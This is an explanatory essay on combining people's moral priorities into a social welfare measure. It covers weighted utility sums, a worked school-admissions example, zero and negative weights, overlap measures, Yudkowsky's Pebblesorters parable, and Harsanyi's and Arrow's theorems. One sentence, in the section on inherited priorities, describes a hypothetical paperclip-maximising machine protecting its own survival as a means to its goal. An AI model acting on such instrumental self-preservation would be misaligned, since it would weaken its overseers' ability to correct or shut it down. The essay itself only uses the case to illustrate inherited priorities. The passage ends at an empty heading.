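# Combining people's moral priorities into one measure of good, and deciding when a priority counts as zero

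## What does it mean to combine people's moral priorities?

Combining people's moral priorities means using what each person cares about, and how much, to produce a single ranking of outcomes for the whole group. Economists and philosophers call this aggregation. It belongs partly to welfare economics, the study of when one state of society is better for its members than another, and partly to social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one. The idea is older than either field. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill judged actions by the total happiness they produce. In 1938 the economist Abram Bergson introduced the term "social welfare function" for a formula that makes precise the value judgements behind a claim about a society's welfare.

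A value here is anything a person may care about, such as freedom or fairness, treated as a scale on which outcomes can be better or worse. A priority, or weight, is a number that represents how much a person cares about one value relative to others.

Suppose a town council proposes to assign school places by lottery instead of letting parents choose. Ana and Ben both value freedom and fairness, but Ana opposes the lottery and Ben supports it. They may agree on every fact, including how many parents will lose their first choice and how many children from poor neighborhoods will get into a better school. Both would reject a scheme that took away nearly all of the parents' freedom to make admissions slightly fairer, and both would accept one that made admissions much fairer while barely reducing that freedom. They disagree about the lottery, which falls between these extremes, because Ana gives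 freedom more weight relative to fairness than Ben does.

### Desires, their objects and their priorities

People can differ in the object of a desire, in the priority they give it, or in whether they have it at all. Most people desire romantic love, but each with a particular person, so they share the desire and differ in its object. Most people also want both company and solitude, but an extrovert wants a lot of company and a little solitude, while an introvert wants the reverse, so they differ in priority. Someone who had no wish for company at all would lack the desire.

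In some old conflicts, the two sides seem to have had more in common than they recognised. People who persecuted homosexuals wanted love and sex just as their victims did, though with partners of a different sex. But people who share a desire can still conflict. Two nationalists in neighbouring countries may each want their own nation to hold a disputed province, with equal intensity, and changing the weights on their priorities won't reconcile them. The same problem can arise when one word on a list of values covers different priorities. If one person is loyal to her family and another to the state, a policy may serve the first loyalty and harm the second, so a single score for "loyalty" will misdescribe the effect on at least one of them.

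A priority can also be negative. Some people dislike following any authority, however legitimate. Such a person may still obey a doctor because he wants health more than he dislikes obeying, but his priority for obedience in itself remains below zero. The weights in a sum should therefore reflect how much a person values each thing for its own sake. If Ben gives points to freedom only because he thinks free people treat one another fairly, and also gives points to fairness, he counts the same gain twice.

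A person's own desires can also conflict. A heroin addict can want the drug and also want not to want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wishes second-order desires, meaning desires about one's other desires. Treating the second-order desire as the person's real priority seems right for the addict, since the drug wrecks other things she cares about. But it seems wrong for a gay man whose upbringing has taught him to be disgusted by his own attractions. Many people would say that his wish to be rid of them is the one that isn't really his. A table with one weight per value assumes that somebody has already settled conflicts like these.

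### What the sum adds together

"The sum of our values" can mean two things. It can mean combining one person's values, as when Ana judges the lottery on freedom and on fairness and reaches an overall verdict. It can also mean combining different people's verdicts, as when we add Ana's to Ben's.

Weighing one person's priorities against each other needs a different justification from weighing them against someone else's. We can learn how Ana trades freedom for fairness by offering her a little more fairness for a little less freedom and varying the amounts until she is indifferent. No similar experiment can compare Ana's priorities with Ben's, because nobody makes choices as both of them at once. The rate for converting a point of hers into a point of his has to come from either a factual judgement that one preference is stronger than the other (an interpersonal comparison) or a moral decision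 to treat the two people alike.

Sums across people can also differ in what they add. Bentham's total adds well-being, or how good each person's life is for that person. A total of moral priorities adds what people judge to be good. For example, if Ana has no children, the lottery would hardly change her own life, but she may still think it is a bad policy for the town.

Adding up people's moral judgements can count some interests twice. Suppose Ben judges policies by their effect on everybody's life, including Ana's. If Ana votes for her own interests, they enter the total through both her vote and Ben's judgement. Someone with many well-wishers would then count for more than someone with none. Adding only well-being avoids this, but leaves out things people care about that don't affect how anyone's life goes, such as keeping a promise to the dead. The case for adding well-being is that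 benefits to two people together make a larger benefit than either alone. Moral judgements are closer to rival opinions on a single question, so the case for adding them has to be either that many opinions are better evidence than one or that each citizen deserves an equal say. Some philosophers would accept neither reason, because they hold that the value of freedom or fairness does not depend on how many people care about it.

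### Utility functions, and where their numbers come from

The usual way to represent a person's preferences is with a utility function. It gives every outcome a number so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person has such a function if her preferences among gambles meet four conditions. She can compare any two options. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. And if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. Theorists who doubt the result most often reject the last condition, called independence.

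The proof also suggests a way to find the numbers. Suppose Ana is considering three school policies: P lets parents choose, Q is the lottery, and R reserves places for families with long ties to the school. She likes P best and R least, so we assign P the number 1 and R the number 0. We then ask her what chance of getting P, and otherwise R, would be just as good as getting Q for certain. If she answers five chances in seven, the number for Q is 5/7, or about 0.71.

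The choice of 0 and 1 for R and P was arbitrary. Setting R at 24 and P at 66 would put Q at 54, still five sevenths of the way from R to P, and the new numbers would predict exactly the same choices. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number changes only the unit, which is the size of one step on the scale. Adding the same amount to each utility moves only the zero point, which is the place on the scale numbered 0. Neither affects what the function describes. The unit and zero point of the Celsius scale are arbitrary in the same way, which is why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Likewise, it is meaningless to say that Q is 2.25 times as good for Ana as R, although 54 is 2.25 times 24. It is meaningful to say that the step from R up to Q is two and a half times the step from Q up to P (30 against 12), because that ratio is the same for every choice of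 unit and zero point.

A weighted sum combines such functions across people. It multiplies each person's utility for an outcome by a number and adds the results:

W(x) = a × U_Ana(x) + b × U_Ben(x) + c × U_Chloe(x)

Here x is a policy, U is a person's utility for it, and a, b and c are the multipliers. The policy with the largest W is the best by this measure. Moving the zero point of Ana's scale shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, at least as long as the sum includes the same people. Changing the unit of her scale can change which policy ranks first, because doubling all her utilities has the same effect as doubling a. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no empirical test could show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If he was right, observation can't determine these multipliers.

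### A worked example

Let Ana, Ben and a third resident, Chloe, each divide 100 points among freedom, fairness and loyalty. Ana gives 60 to freedom, 40 to fairness and none to loyalty. Ben gives 30, 65 and 5. Chloe gives 1, 9 and 90. Each policy achieves each value to some degree between 0 and 1, and the three residents agree on these degrees:

| Policy | Freedom | Fairness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
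| P (parents choose) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Q (lottery) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| R (families with long ties) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A person's score for a policy is the sum, over the three values, of points times degree. Ana's score for P is 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2, which comes to 66. Treating these scores as utilities, with every multiplier set to 1, gives the following totals:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
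| Ana (60/40/0) | 66.0 | 54.0 | 24.0 |
| Ben (30/65/5) | 47.5 | 68.5 | 30.0 |
| Chloe (1/9/90) | 21.6 | 26.4 | 83.9 |
| Total | 135.1 | 148.9 | 137.9 |

The lottery wins, though only Ben puts it first. Adding the points before scoring the policies gives the same result. The three residents together give freedom 91 points, fairness 114 and loyalty 95, and Q is the policy that does well on fairness.

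The order of the other two policies is more surprising. R has a higher total than P, even though Ana and Ben both prefer P and R would lose a majority vote. Ana's preference for P over R is worth 42 points and Ben's is worth 17.5, which together make 59.5, while Chloe's preference for R over P is worth 62.3. Unlike a vote, the sum takes the size of each preference into account, so the result depends on whether a point from Chloe is the same size as a point from Ana or Ben.

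The weights also show where Ana and Ben disagree. Leaving loyalty aside, Ana will give up some freedom for fairness only if the gain in fairness is more than 1.5 times the loss of freedom (60 divided by 40). Ben needs a gain of only about 0.46 times the loss (30 divided by 65). They therefore disagree only about exchanges in which the ratio of gain to loss is between about 0.46 and 1.5. Moving from P to Q reduces freedom by 0.6 and increases fairness by 0.6, a ratio of 1, which is within that range.

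### What the addition has already assumed

The arithmetic is easy because it rests on several contestable assumptions. The residents had to use the same list of values, and what is on the list affects the result. Suppose the council adds piety, on which all three policies score 0.5, and Chloe moves half of her points to it, halving each of her other weights. She still ranks the policies as before, and she would still trade freedom, fairness and loyalty against one another at the same rates. But her scores are now closer together, and the totals become 149.3 for P, 160.7 for Q and about 121 for R. R drops from second place to last because Chloe also cares about something on which the policies do not differ. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each word and agrees that the lottery achieves 0.9 of fairness. Someone who thinks fairness means rewarding merit would dispute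 that figure, whatever the weights.

The rule that everyone gets 100 points is easier to defend as a moral decision, in the spirit of one person, one vote, than as a factual claim that all people care equally strongly about moral questions taken together. The factual claim is doubtful, since some people worry a great deal about school admissions and others hardly care. Equal points do not give people equal influence. The gap between Chloe's best and worst policies is 62.3 points, against 42 for Ana and 38.5 for Ben, because she put nearly everything on one value and the policies differ sharply on it. The lottery's victory also depends on the equal totals. If Chloe gets 120 points, divided in the same proportions, R beats Q by 154.7 to 154.2, even though her preferences, including those among gambles, have not changed. Normalisation, which means rescaling everyone's utilities by a common rule,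 is an attempt to make this choice of scale on principle.

The scores also assume constant trade-offs. For Ana, 0.1 of freedom is always worth 0.15 of fairness, whether the town has plenty of freedom or hardly any. But many people care less about adding to a value the more of it their society already has. In a free but very unfair society, for example, they would want more fairness.

A compromise policy shows the difference. It achieves 0.6 of freedom, 0.6 of fairness and 0.2 of loyalty, exactly midway between P and Q. With constant trade-offs, its score must also be midway, at 142, so it can never beat both P and Q. If we instead replace each degree of achievement with its square root, a common way to represent diminishing returns, and keep everyone's points the same, the compromise scores 201.3 and the lottery 200.5, so the town should choose the compromise.

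## If zero is allowed as a priority, does everyone share the same values?

On a hopeful view of moral conflict, nearly all people have the same basic desires and differ only in how much weight they give them. If so, Ana and Ben's quarrel over the school lottery is typical of moral disputes. Each side already wants some of what the other wants, so a compromise can give both part of what they want. But if weights can be zero, the view is trivially true of everyone, because a person who lacks a desire can be described as giving it zero weight.

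Discussions of artificial intelligence often use the example of a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Sherlock Holmes seems to have nothing in common with it. He works for the mental challenge, and would pass up an easy case that would catch a serial killer to take a hard one about a stolen diamond. He has no interest in paperclips, and the machine has no interest in mental challenges. But if zero counts as a priority, we can say that Holmes gives mental stimulation a high priority and paperclips a priority of zero, while the machine does the reverse. Each then has a priority for both things, so they have the same desires and differ only in their priorities.

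We can give any two people the same list of values by including everything that either of them cares about and writing a zero wherever one of them doesn't care about an item. The zeros never change how anyone ranks outcomes, because zero times any degree of achievement is zero. The same method works for a whole population, with a longer list.

We don't even need to know what the people value. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility function. We can treat "how good the outcome is by Ana's utility function" as one value and "how good it is by Ben's" as another. Ana gives these values weights of 1 and 0, and Ben gives them 0 and 1. Once again they share all their values, but only because we count a value as theirs even when they give it no weight.

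The zeros are still useful for bookkeeping, because we need a common list to add up people's points. Ana's zero for loyalty let us add her points to Chloe's, but it gave us no reason to think that Ana cares about loyalty.

A defender of the hopeful view can reply that zero was never meant to count. Someone who says that two cakes have the same ingredients in different proportions means that both contain some of each ingredient. Similarly, two people share a value only if both give it a positive weight. The claim that everyone shares the same values can now be false, and it probably is. Almost everyone wants to eat, but people with certain eating disorders don't, and a few people seem to have no sympathy for anyone. The defender can make the weaker claim that most people give some weight to most of the same things, but only evidence such as surveys of values could settle whether that is true.

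### Negative and inherited priorities

Ruling out zero still allows negative weights. Most people give a negative weight to having their hand in acid, though a masochist might give it a positive one. We can often remove a minus sign by renaming the value. Suppose Dan gives obedience −20 points. If a policy involves obedience to degree d, it adds −20 × d to his score, which equals 20 × (1 − d) − 20. The final −20 only moves the zero point of his scale, so Dan ranks policies as he would if he gave 20 points to independence, defined as the absence of obedience.

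But renaming a value doesn't make two people agree if their weights for it have opposite signs. If Ella gives obedience 20 points, she gives independence −20, and she and Dan are opposed under either name. Sharing a value has to mean giving it weights with the same sign. If any nonzero weight counted, a torturer and a doctor would share a value, because both pay close attention to how much a person suffers.

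A priority can also come from another goal. The blogger Alicorn writes in *Wanting to Want* that she wants a job to get money, money to buy chocolate, chocolate for its pleasant taste, and the pleasant taste for its own sake. The paperclip machine gives no weight to its survival for its own sake, but it will protect itself because it can make more paperclips if it lasts longer. A rescuer who expects to save many more people may likewise protect her own life ahead of a stranger's without thinking that hers matters more.

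If we count these inherited priorities, almost everyone shares some priority with everyone else. Holmes and the machine both want to survive, and both can use money. This gives them little basis for harmony, since they would compete for the same money and spend it on different things. Their shared interest in money would also disappear if money stopped being useful to one of them.

Inherited priorities make it harder to tell from people's choices what they value. An observer who saw Dan obey his doctor for the sake of his health might conclude that he likes being told what to do. If Dan gives health 60 points and the doctor's orders would improve it by a third, the gain of 20 points exactly cancels his dislike of obeying. He is then indifferent between obeying and not obeying, like someone who cares about neither health nor obedience.

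### How a new description removes a zero

Even when we consider only what people want for its own sake, whether a priority counts as zero can depend on how we describe their preferences. Suppose a voter cares about the quality of schools in the north of her town, x, but not about their quality in the south, y. Her weights on x and y are 1 and 0. We could instead describe each policy by the total quality, s = x + y, and the north's lead over the south, d = x − y. Since x = s/2 + d/2, her weights on s and d are both 1/2. She ranks the policies as before, but neither weight is zero, and she now appears to care about schools in the whole town.

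The same change can create a zero. In general, weights of a and b on x and y become (a + b)/2 on s and (a − b)/2 on d. A neighbour who gives equal weight to north and south has no zero in the original description, but in the new one he gives weight to the total and zero weight to the north's lead.

If we allow values to be mixed this freely, how much two people appear to share depends on the mixtures we choose. If we treat Ana's and Ben's own utility functions as the two values, they have nothing in common, although both care about freedom and fairness. Other mixtures would give both of them a positive weight on every value. For people who care about something and whose scores are weighted sums, the choice of mixtures never affects whether they rank everything identically or in exactly opposite ways, but any other pair can be made to share all their values or none.

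There is still a good reason to prefer the first description of the voter. Suppose the southern schools get worse while the northern ones stay the same, and she doesn't mind. The simple explanation is that she doesn't care about the southern schools. If we describe her values in terms of totals and leads, we have to say that she is sorry about the fall in total quality and pleased by the north's bigger lead, and that the two feelings always cancel exactly. That would be an odd coincidence, and she may be neither public-spirited nor spiteful. But this is an argument about psychology, and the numbers fit both descriptions equally well. So anyone who says that two people share a value has to defend a particular way of dividing values up.

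### Measuring how much two people share

Suppose freedom, fairness and loyalty are the right divisions. Ana gives them 60, 40 and 0 points, Ben gives them 30, 65 and 5, and Chloe gives them 1, 9 and 90. If giving a value any points counts as holding it, Ben and Chloe share all three values, while Ana and Ben share only two. Yet Ben's priorities are much closer to Ana's than to Chloe's.

A cut-off, meaning a weight above zero below which we treat a desire as absent, can correct this. The result depends heavily on where we put it:

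| A value counts if its weight is | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | freedom, fairness | all three | all three |
| at least 2 | freedom, fairness | all three | fairness, loyalty |
| at least 10 | freedom, fairness | freedom, fairness | loyalty |

With a cut-off of 10, Ana and Ben have the same values and Chloe shares none with either. With a cut-off of 2, Chloe shares fairness with Ana, and fairness and loyalty with Ben. Whether a 9-point concern for fairness counts in full or not at all depends on the cut-off.

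We could use a cut-off only to decide which values people share, and leave the sum of their scores alone. Also deleting the small weights from the sum can change the result. The policy that favours families with long ties originally beat parental choice by 2.8 points. If we delete Ben's 5 points for loyalty and Chloe's 10 for freedom and fairness, the two policies tie at 130.5.

A graded measure avoids the need for a line. For each value, we take the smaller of the two people's weights, and we add up the results:

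points in common = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + min(a₃, b₃)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are one person's points for the three values, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the other's. Ana and Ben have 30 + 40 + 0 = 70 points in common. Ana and Chloe have 1 + 9 + 0 = 10, and Ben and Chloe have 15. Two people with identical priorities would have 100, and Holmes and the paperclip machine would have 0. Filling out the list with zeros doesn't change the total, because the smaller of zero and any positive number is zero. With this measure, we can test a claim such as "any two strangers share 95 per cent of their values".

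The overlap measure works only for an agreed list of values. If we merge freedom and fairness into a single value called "justice", Ana gives it 100 points and Ben gives it 95, so their overlap jumps from 70 to 95. Merging values can never reduce the overlap, so splitting them can never increase it. Adding a value everyone shares also makes people look more alike. If all three residents moved half their points to avoiding starvation, Ana and Chloe would have 55 points in common instead of 10, without getting any closer on schools. Negative weights need a further rule, such as counting no overlap when the signs differ.

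The measure also doesn't predict who will take the same side. Ana and Ben share 70 points, but she prefers parental choice and he prefers the lottery. Chloe shares only 15 points with Ben, but she also prefers the lottery.

### Whether something counts and how much it counts

How much weight people give a value often affects what they do more than whether they recognise it at all. For example, three officials dividing a health budget might each have 100 points to split between saving lives and equality. Farah gives all 100 to saving lives, George gives 95 to saving lives and 5 to equality, and Hana gives 50 to each. George and Hana both recognise equality, and Farah gives it zero. But Farah and George have 95 points in common and will support nearly all the same programmes, while George and Hana have only 55 in common and will often disagree.

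It is easier to argue about whether something matters than about how much. A philosopher can show that equality matters by describing two situations that differ only in equality and asking which is better. To find out how much it matters, she would have to compare it with many other things in many situations, and people's answers may be inconsistent. Many people think it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but right to push him to save a billion. Few have tried to work out, even roughly, the number at which their answer would change.

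The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought philosophers could do useful work without settling such questions. He imagined a group choosing a restaurant by food, price and distance. One member then points out that nobody has considered the décor. She has improved the discussion even if she can't say how much the décor matters. That seems right, but it is risky when the stakes are high. If advisers get credit for pointing out neglected considerations and never have to weigh them, a health programme may spend money on something that matters only slightly and save fewer lives.

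Someone who gives a value zero weight in itself can even act on it more reliably than someone who gives it positive weight. Suppose Iris thinks promises matter only because breaking them damages trust, and she counts that damage as 50 points. Jack counts the damage as 15 points and gives keeping a promise another 15 in itself. If breaking a promise would bring a benefit worth 40 points, Iris will keep it, and Jack, whose total is only 30, will break it.

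### Can a difference of weight become a difference of subject?

Some minds may differ from ours so much that it is misleading to say they have different priorities. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a parable by the essayist and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the Pebblesorters, a species whose whole purpose in life is to make correct heaps of pebbles. They can't explain what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader built a heap of 91 pebbles, and his followers copied it for centuries before their descendants decided that 91 was incorrect. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

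The Pebblesorters care about prime numbers without knowing it. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 pebbles are both incorrect by that standard, because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103. They can therefore make mistakes about heaps, argue about them and learn from the arguments.

A human who knew all this would agree with the parable's Pebblesorters about which heaps are prime and still see no point in building them. A machine could likewise recognise that 8 isn't prime and not care, although the Pebblesorters expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to reject a heap of 8.

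If zeros count, humans and Pebblesorters share all their values, because humans give prime heaps a weight of zero and Pebblesorters give fairness a weight of zero. Yudkowsky describes the difference another way in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), arguing that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. On his account, a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils will do different things, but they don't disagree. By the same argument, Pebblesorters aren't mistaken about morality, because they care about something else.

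The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this makes ordinary disagreement disappear too. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means only that his own moral standard forbids it, Sally has no reason to deny what he said. Yudkowsky replied that people don't directly know what their own standards imply. Bob may have false beliefs about fetuses or a confused idea of consciousness, or he may still be influenced by an upbringing he now rejects. So he and Sally may share a standard that neither has fully worked out, and one of them may be wrong about it. Yudkowsky thinks their standards needn't be identical, only "similar up to the third decimal place", or similar enough that they should give similar answers on the issue at hand. He warns against telling people that you and they are merely pursuing different goals, and he wouldn't say it even of a psychopath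 who would choose to take a cure if fully informed.

Chappell was not satisfied, because he thinks Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument would ever move one of them. He holds that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, and that people can be incurably unreasonable. On his view, a stubborn person can be talking about the same subject as everyone else and be wrong about it. But he needs a standard that doesn't depend on what Bob or Sally would come to accept, and he can't get one from their weights.

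Ana and Ben also pose a problem for Yudkowsky's tolerance for small differences. Ana gives freedom 0.6 of her total weight and Ben gives it 0.3, a difference in the first decimal place. They agree about lopsided exchanges of freedom for fairness but disagree about more even ones, such as the lottery. If people share a subject only where their standards give similar answers, Ana and Ben share one on the questions where they already agree, but not when they argue about the lottery.

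Yudkowsky can avoid this result by treating the points as first estimates. Perhaps Ana and Ben would settle on similar weights if they knew all the facts and had heard all the arguments. In that case, they disagree now and at least one of them is mistaken. If their weights would still differ, on his account they only thought they disagreed. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, a later essay, he similarly concludes that people who attach different functions to the word "fair" want different things. Nobody knows which case describes Ana and Ben, so Yudkowsky's advice to treat the question as shared until proven otherwise is sensible.

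Ana and Ben may also be talking about the same thing without either being wrong. Several balances of freedom and fairness might be equally good, just as a country with a slightly larger welfare state may be neither better nor worse than one with slightly lower taxes. Ana and Ben would then prefer different balances because of their temperaments. They would still be in conflict, since the town has to adopt one policy or the other.

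None of these accounts gives a weight at which people with different priorities stop talking about the same subject. The clearest change comes at zero, where facts about a value stop being reasons to choose one option over another. Chloe gives freedom only 1 point, but if two policies were otherwise equal, she would choose the freer one. Evidence that she had misjudged their effects on freedom could change her mind.

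In practice, freedom would rarely affect Chloe's choice. She gives loyalty 90 points, so even the complete loss of freedom would matter no more to her than a drop of about 0.011 in loyalty. If two policies are equally fair and differ by more than that in loyalty, no fact about freedom will change which one she chooses. So on most questions, Ana would have as little success appealing to freedom with Chloe as with a Pebblesorter, who would care about freedom only if it affected the heaps.

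## Why can almost any two sets of preferences be added together, and when can they not?

Two parties' utilities can be added even if they share no values, as long as each has a utility function. The town can add Ana's utilities to Chloe's even though Ana has little hope of persuading Chloe by appealing to freedom, and we could likewise add Sherlock Holmes's to the paperclip machine's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a group with a coherent ranking that respects its members' preferences must rank options as if it were adding their utilities.

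### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among gambles, and the group's ranking of those gambles, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity, a rule economists call the Pareto condition. Greaves uses a strong form of this rule in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. It requires the group to rank A at least as high as B if everyone does, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers A. With this strong form, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member.

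Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with almost no mathematics. Suppose Kim and Lee will each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Kim's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Lee's for a strawberry is 0.8. On the group's scale, W, two bananas count as 1 and two coconuts as 0. We want to find W if Kim gets an apple and Lee gets a strawberry.

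Compare two ways of using a coin. In one, heads gives Kim the apple and Lee the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Kim the apple and Lee a coconut, and tails gives Kim a coconut and Lee the strawberry. Either way, Kim has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Lee has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them minds which method we use, so by the Pareto condition the group must be indifferent too. Since two coconuts count as 0, this means that

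½ W(apple, strawberry) = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides, we find that the value of handing out both fruits is the sum of the values of handing out each one alone. When only Kim's fruit varies, the group must agree with Kim, who finds an apple exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana. So W(apple, coconut) is 0.6 × a, where a is the group's number for a banana for Kim and a coconut for Lee. If b is its number for the reverse, then

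W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6 × a + 0.8 × b

The same reasoning applied to two bananas gives a + b = 1, and the Pareto condition requires both numbers to be positive. The premises don't restrict a and b any further, so a group could set both at 0.5, or set a at 0.99 and b at 0.01, and still meet every condition.

Fruit is easier to handle than school policy, because Kim and Lee can get different fruits while the whole town gets the same policy. The theorem still holds in the town, although more than one set of multipliers may fit the same ranking. With constant trade-offs, every resident finds a compromise exactly midway between parental choice and the lottery as good as a coin toss between the two, so the group must also put it midway. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, build their proof from cases like this. They also mention that Harsanyi's original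 proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired, and that he did not say how to set the multipliers. Any method of setting them, such as normalisation, needs further assumptions.

Critics have questioned both the premises and the meaning of the result. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence condition to groups. Suppose a good school has one place left and two children have equal claims to it. If the group is indifferent about which child gets the place, independence requires it to be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the place to one of them outright. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fair. A defender of the theorem can reply that getting a place by a fair draw and getting it by favouritism are different outcomes, so someone like Ben, who values fairness, can give them different utilities.

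Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from preferences between gambles need not measure how well off people are. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their total utility is about 3.2, although their total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that well-being had no precise unit before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi wasn't confusing utility with some other quantity that people already knew how to measure. Moral priorities are ambiguous in a similar way. When Ana says that the lottery is as good as five chances in seven of parental choice, her answer may reflect her dislike of gambling with children's schooling as well as her opinion of the lottery.

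### Why a sum always exists

The converse of the theorem is easier to prove. A sum of two utility functions with positive weights gives every outcome a number, and ranking gambles by the expected value of that number meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The expected value of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so the ranking also respects unanimity.

We can therefore construct a "common value" for Holmes and the paperclip machine. If Holmes gets one unit of utility from each difficult case and the machine gets one from every thousand paperclips, a world with three difficult cases and 5,000 paperclips scores 8. Someone who maximised this total would be coherent, and would give up a difficult case for 1,001 paperclips. Neither Holmes nor the machine has any reason to share this goal, except that each would prefer it to the other getting everything.

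We can construct even more preferences if we allow negative multipliers. Harsanyi's 1955 version of the theorem used a weaker condition, Pareto indifference, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that a multiplier need not be positive under this condition. Peitler and Schlag point out that if people's preferences are diverse enough, every possible preference over the available options is a linear combination of theirs (a weighted sum that may include negative multipliers and a constant).

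With only three school policies, Ana and Ben are already diverse enough. Chloe's scores turn out to be a combination of theirs:

U_Chloe(x) = 129.5 − 1.275 × U_Ana(x) − 0.5 × U_Ben(x)

Ana gives the policy favouring families with long ties a score of 24 and Ben gives it 30, so the formula gives 129.5 − 30.6 − 15 = 83.9, which is Chloe's score. The formula also gives Chloe's scores for the other two policies. If the council adopted all of Chloe's opinions, it could truthfully say that it had combined Ana's with Ben's, even though it would be choosing the policy that Ana and Ben both like least.

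This is possible because Pareto indifference restricts a group only where its members are all indifferent, and Ana and Ben are never both indifferent between two different gambles on these policies. The more people differ, the fewer such cases there are, and with enough diversity there are none, so the group can rank the options however it likes. Some theorists still prefer Pareto indifference to stronger conditions. Pitis (2023) keeps it in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a paper about artificial agents that serve several people, so that the group may do the opposite of what a sociopath wants when no one else cares about the choice.

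The strong Pareto condition rules out Chloe's ranking as a combination of Ana's and Ben's, but it doesn't determine which policy wins. If only Ana and Ben are counted, both with positive multipliers, the policy favouring long ties always comes last. Parental choice wins if Ana's multiplier is more than 1.75 times Ben's, and the lottery wins if it is less. If Chloe also has a positive multiplier, any of the three policies can win. So if we know only that a group maximises some positive weighted sum, we know that it is coherent and never overrides a unanimous preference, but not whose preferences it mostly follows.

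### People who want exactly opposite things

Dan gives obedience −20 points and Ella gives it 20. If neither cares about anything else and we add their scores with equal multipliers, every outcome scores 0, so the group is indifferent between all policies even if Dan and Ella both feel strongly. If we raise Ella's multiplier from 1 to 1.01, the total becomes 0.2 times the degree of obedience, and the group ranks everything exactly as Ella does. Whatever multipliers we choose, the group is either indifferent or has the same ranking as Dan or Ella.

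The sum becomes more useful when they also share a value. If both give 60 points to health, their opinions about obedience cancel and the group pursues health. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar proposal for charities. Groups for and against gun control could agree to withdraw equal amounts from their campaigns and give the money to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries. The balance between the campaigns would stay the same.

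Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests several reasons why charities don't already do this. Each side may think its own campaign achieves more per dollar, and the less effective side won't want to admit it by accepting an unequal exchange rate. The two sides' work may also not cancel exactly, since an organisation like Planned Parenthood provides medical services as well as lobbying. And some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on. So even people with opposite political aims rarely make donations whose effects are exactly opposite.

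### Rankings without strengths

So far we have assumed that everyone has a utility function. Suppose instead that the residents submit only rankings, which differ from those in the earlier example. Ana ranks parental choice first, the lottery second and long ties third. Ben ranks the lottery first, then long ties, then parental choice. Chloe ranks long ties first, then parental choice, then the lottery. Majority voting then produces a cycle, because two of the three residents prefer parental choice to the lottery, two prefer the lottery to long ties, and two prefer long ties to parental choice.

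The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, it must not let one person dictate the result, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

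An example by the economist David Pearce, which Peitler and Schlag discuss, makes the last condition look unreasonable. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and doctors cure the fifth. Four children prefer x, and a rule based only on rankings of x and y can't take into account that their preference is trivial. To see that it is trivial, we have to compare the extra toy with something else, such as the child's own death. If death counts as 0, survival with 1,001 toys counts as 1, and losing one toy lowers a child's score by 0.001, then x scores 4 and y scores at least 4.9.

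Even if everyone has a utility function, Peitler and Schlag show that a similar impossibility remains when the rule must ignore everything outside the set of available options and may not let that set affect its ranking. To say that the dying child's loss is bigger than four gains of one toy each, we need a way to compare gains and losses between children. Hammond identifies the avoidance of such interpersonal comparisons as Arrow's crucial assumption. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, explain that Harsanyi escapes Arrow's result by assuming expected utility and also dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives. Harsanyi's theorem takes one population as given, so we can choose any multipliers for it, whereas Arrow wanted a rule for every possible population, which must include a method for choosing the multipliers.

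### People who disagree about the facts

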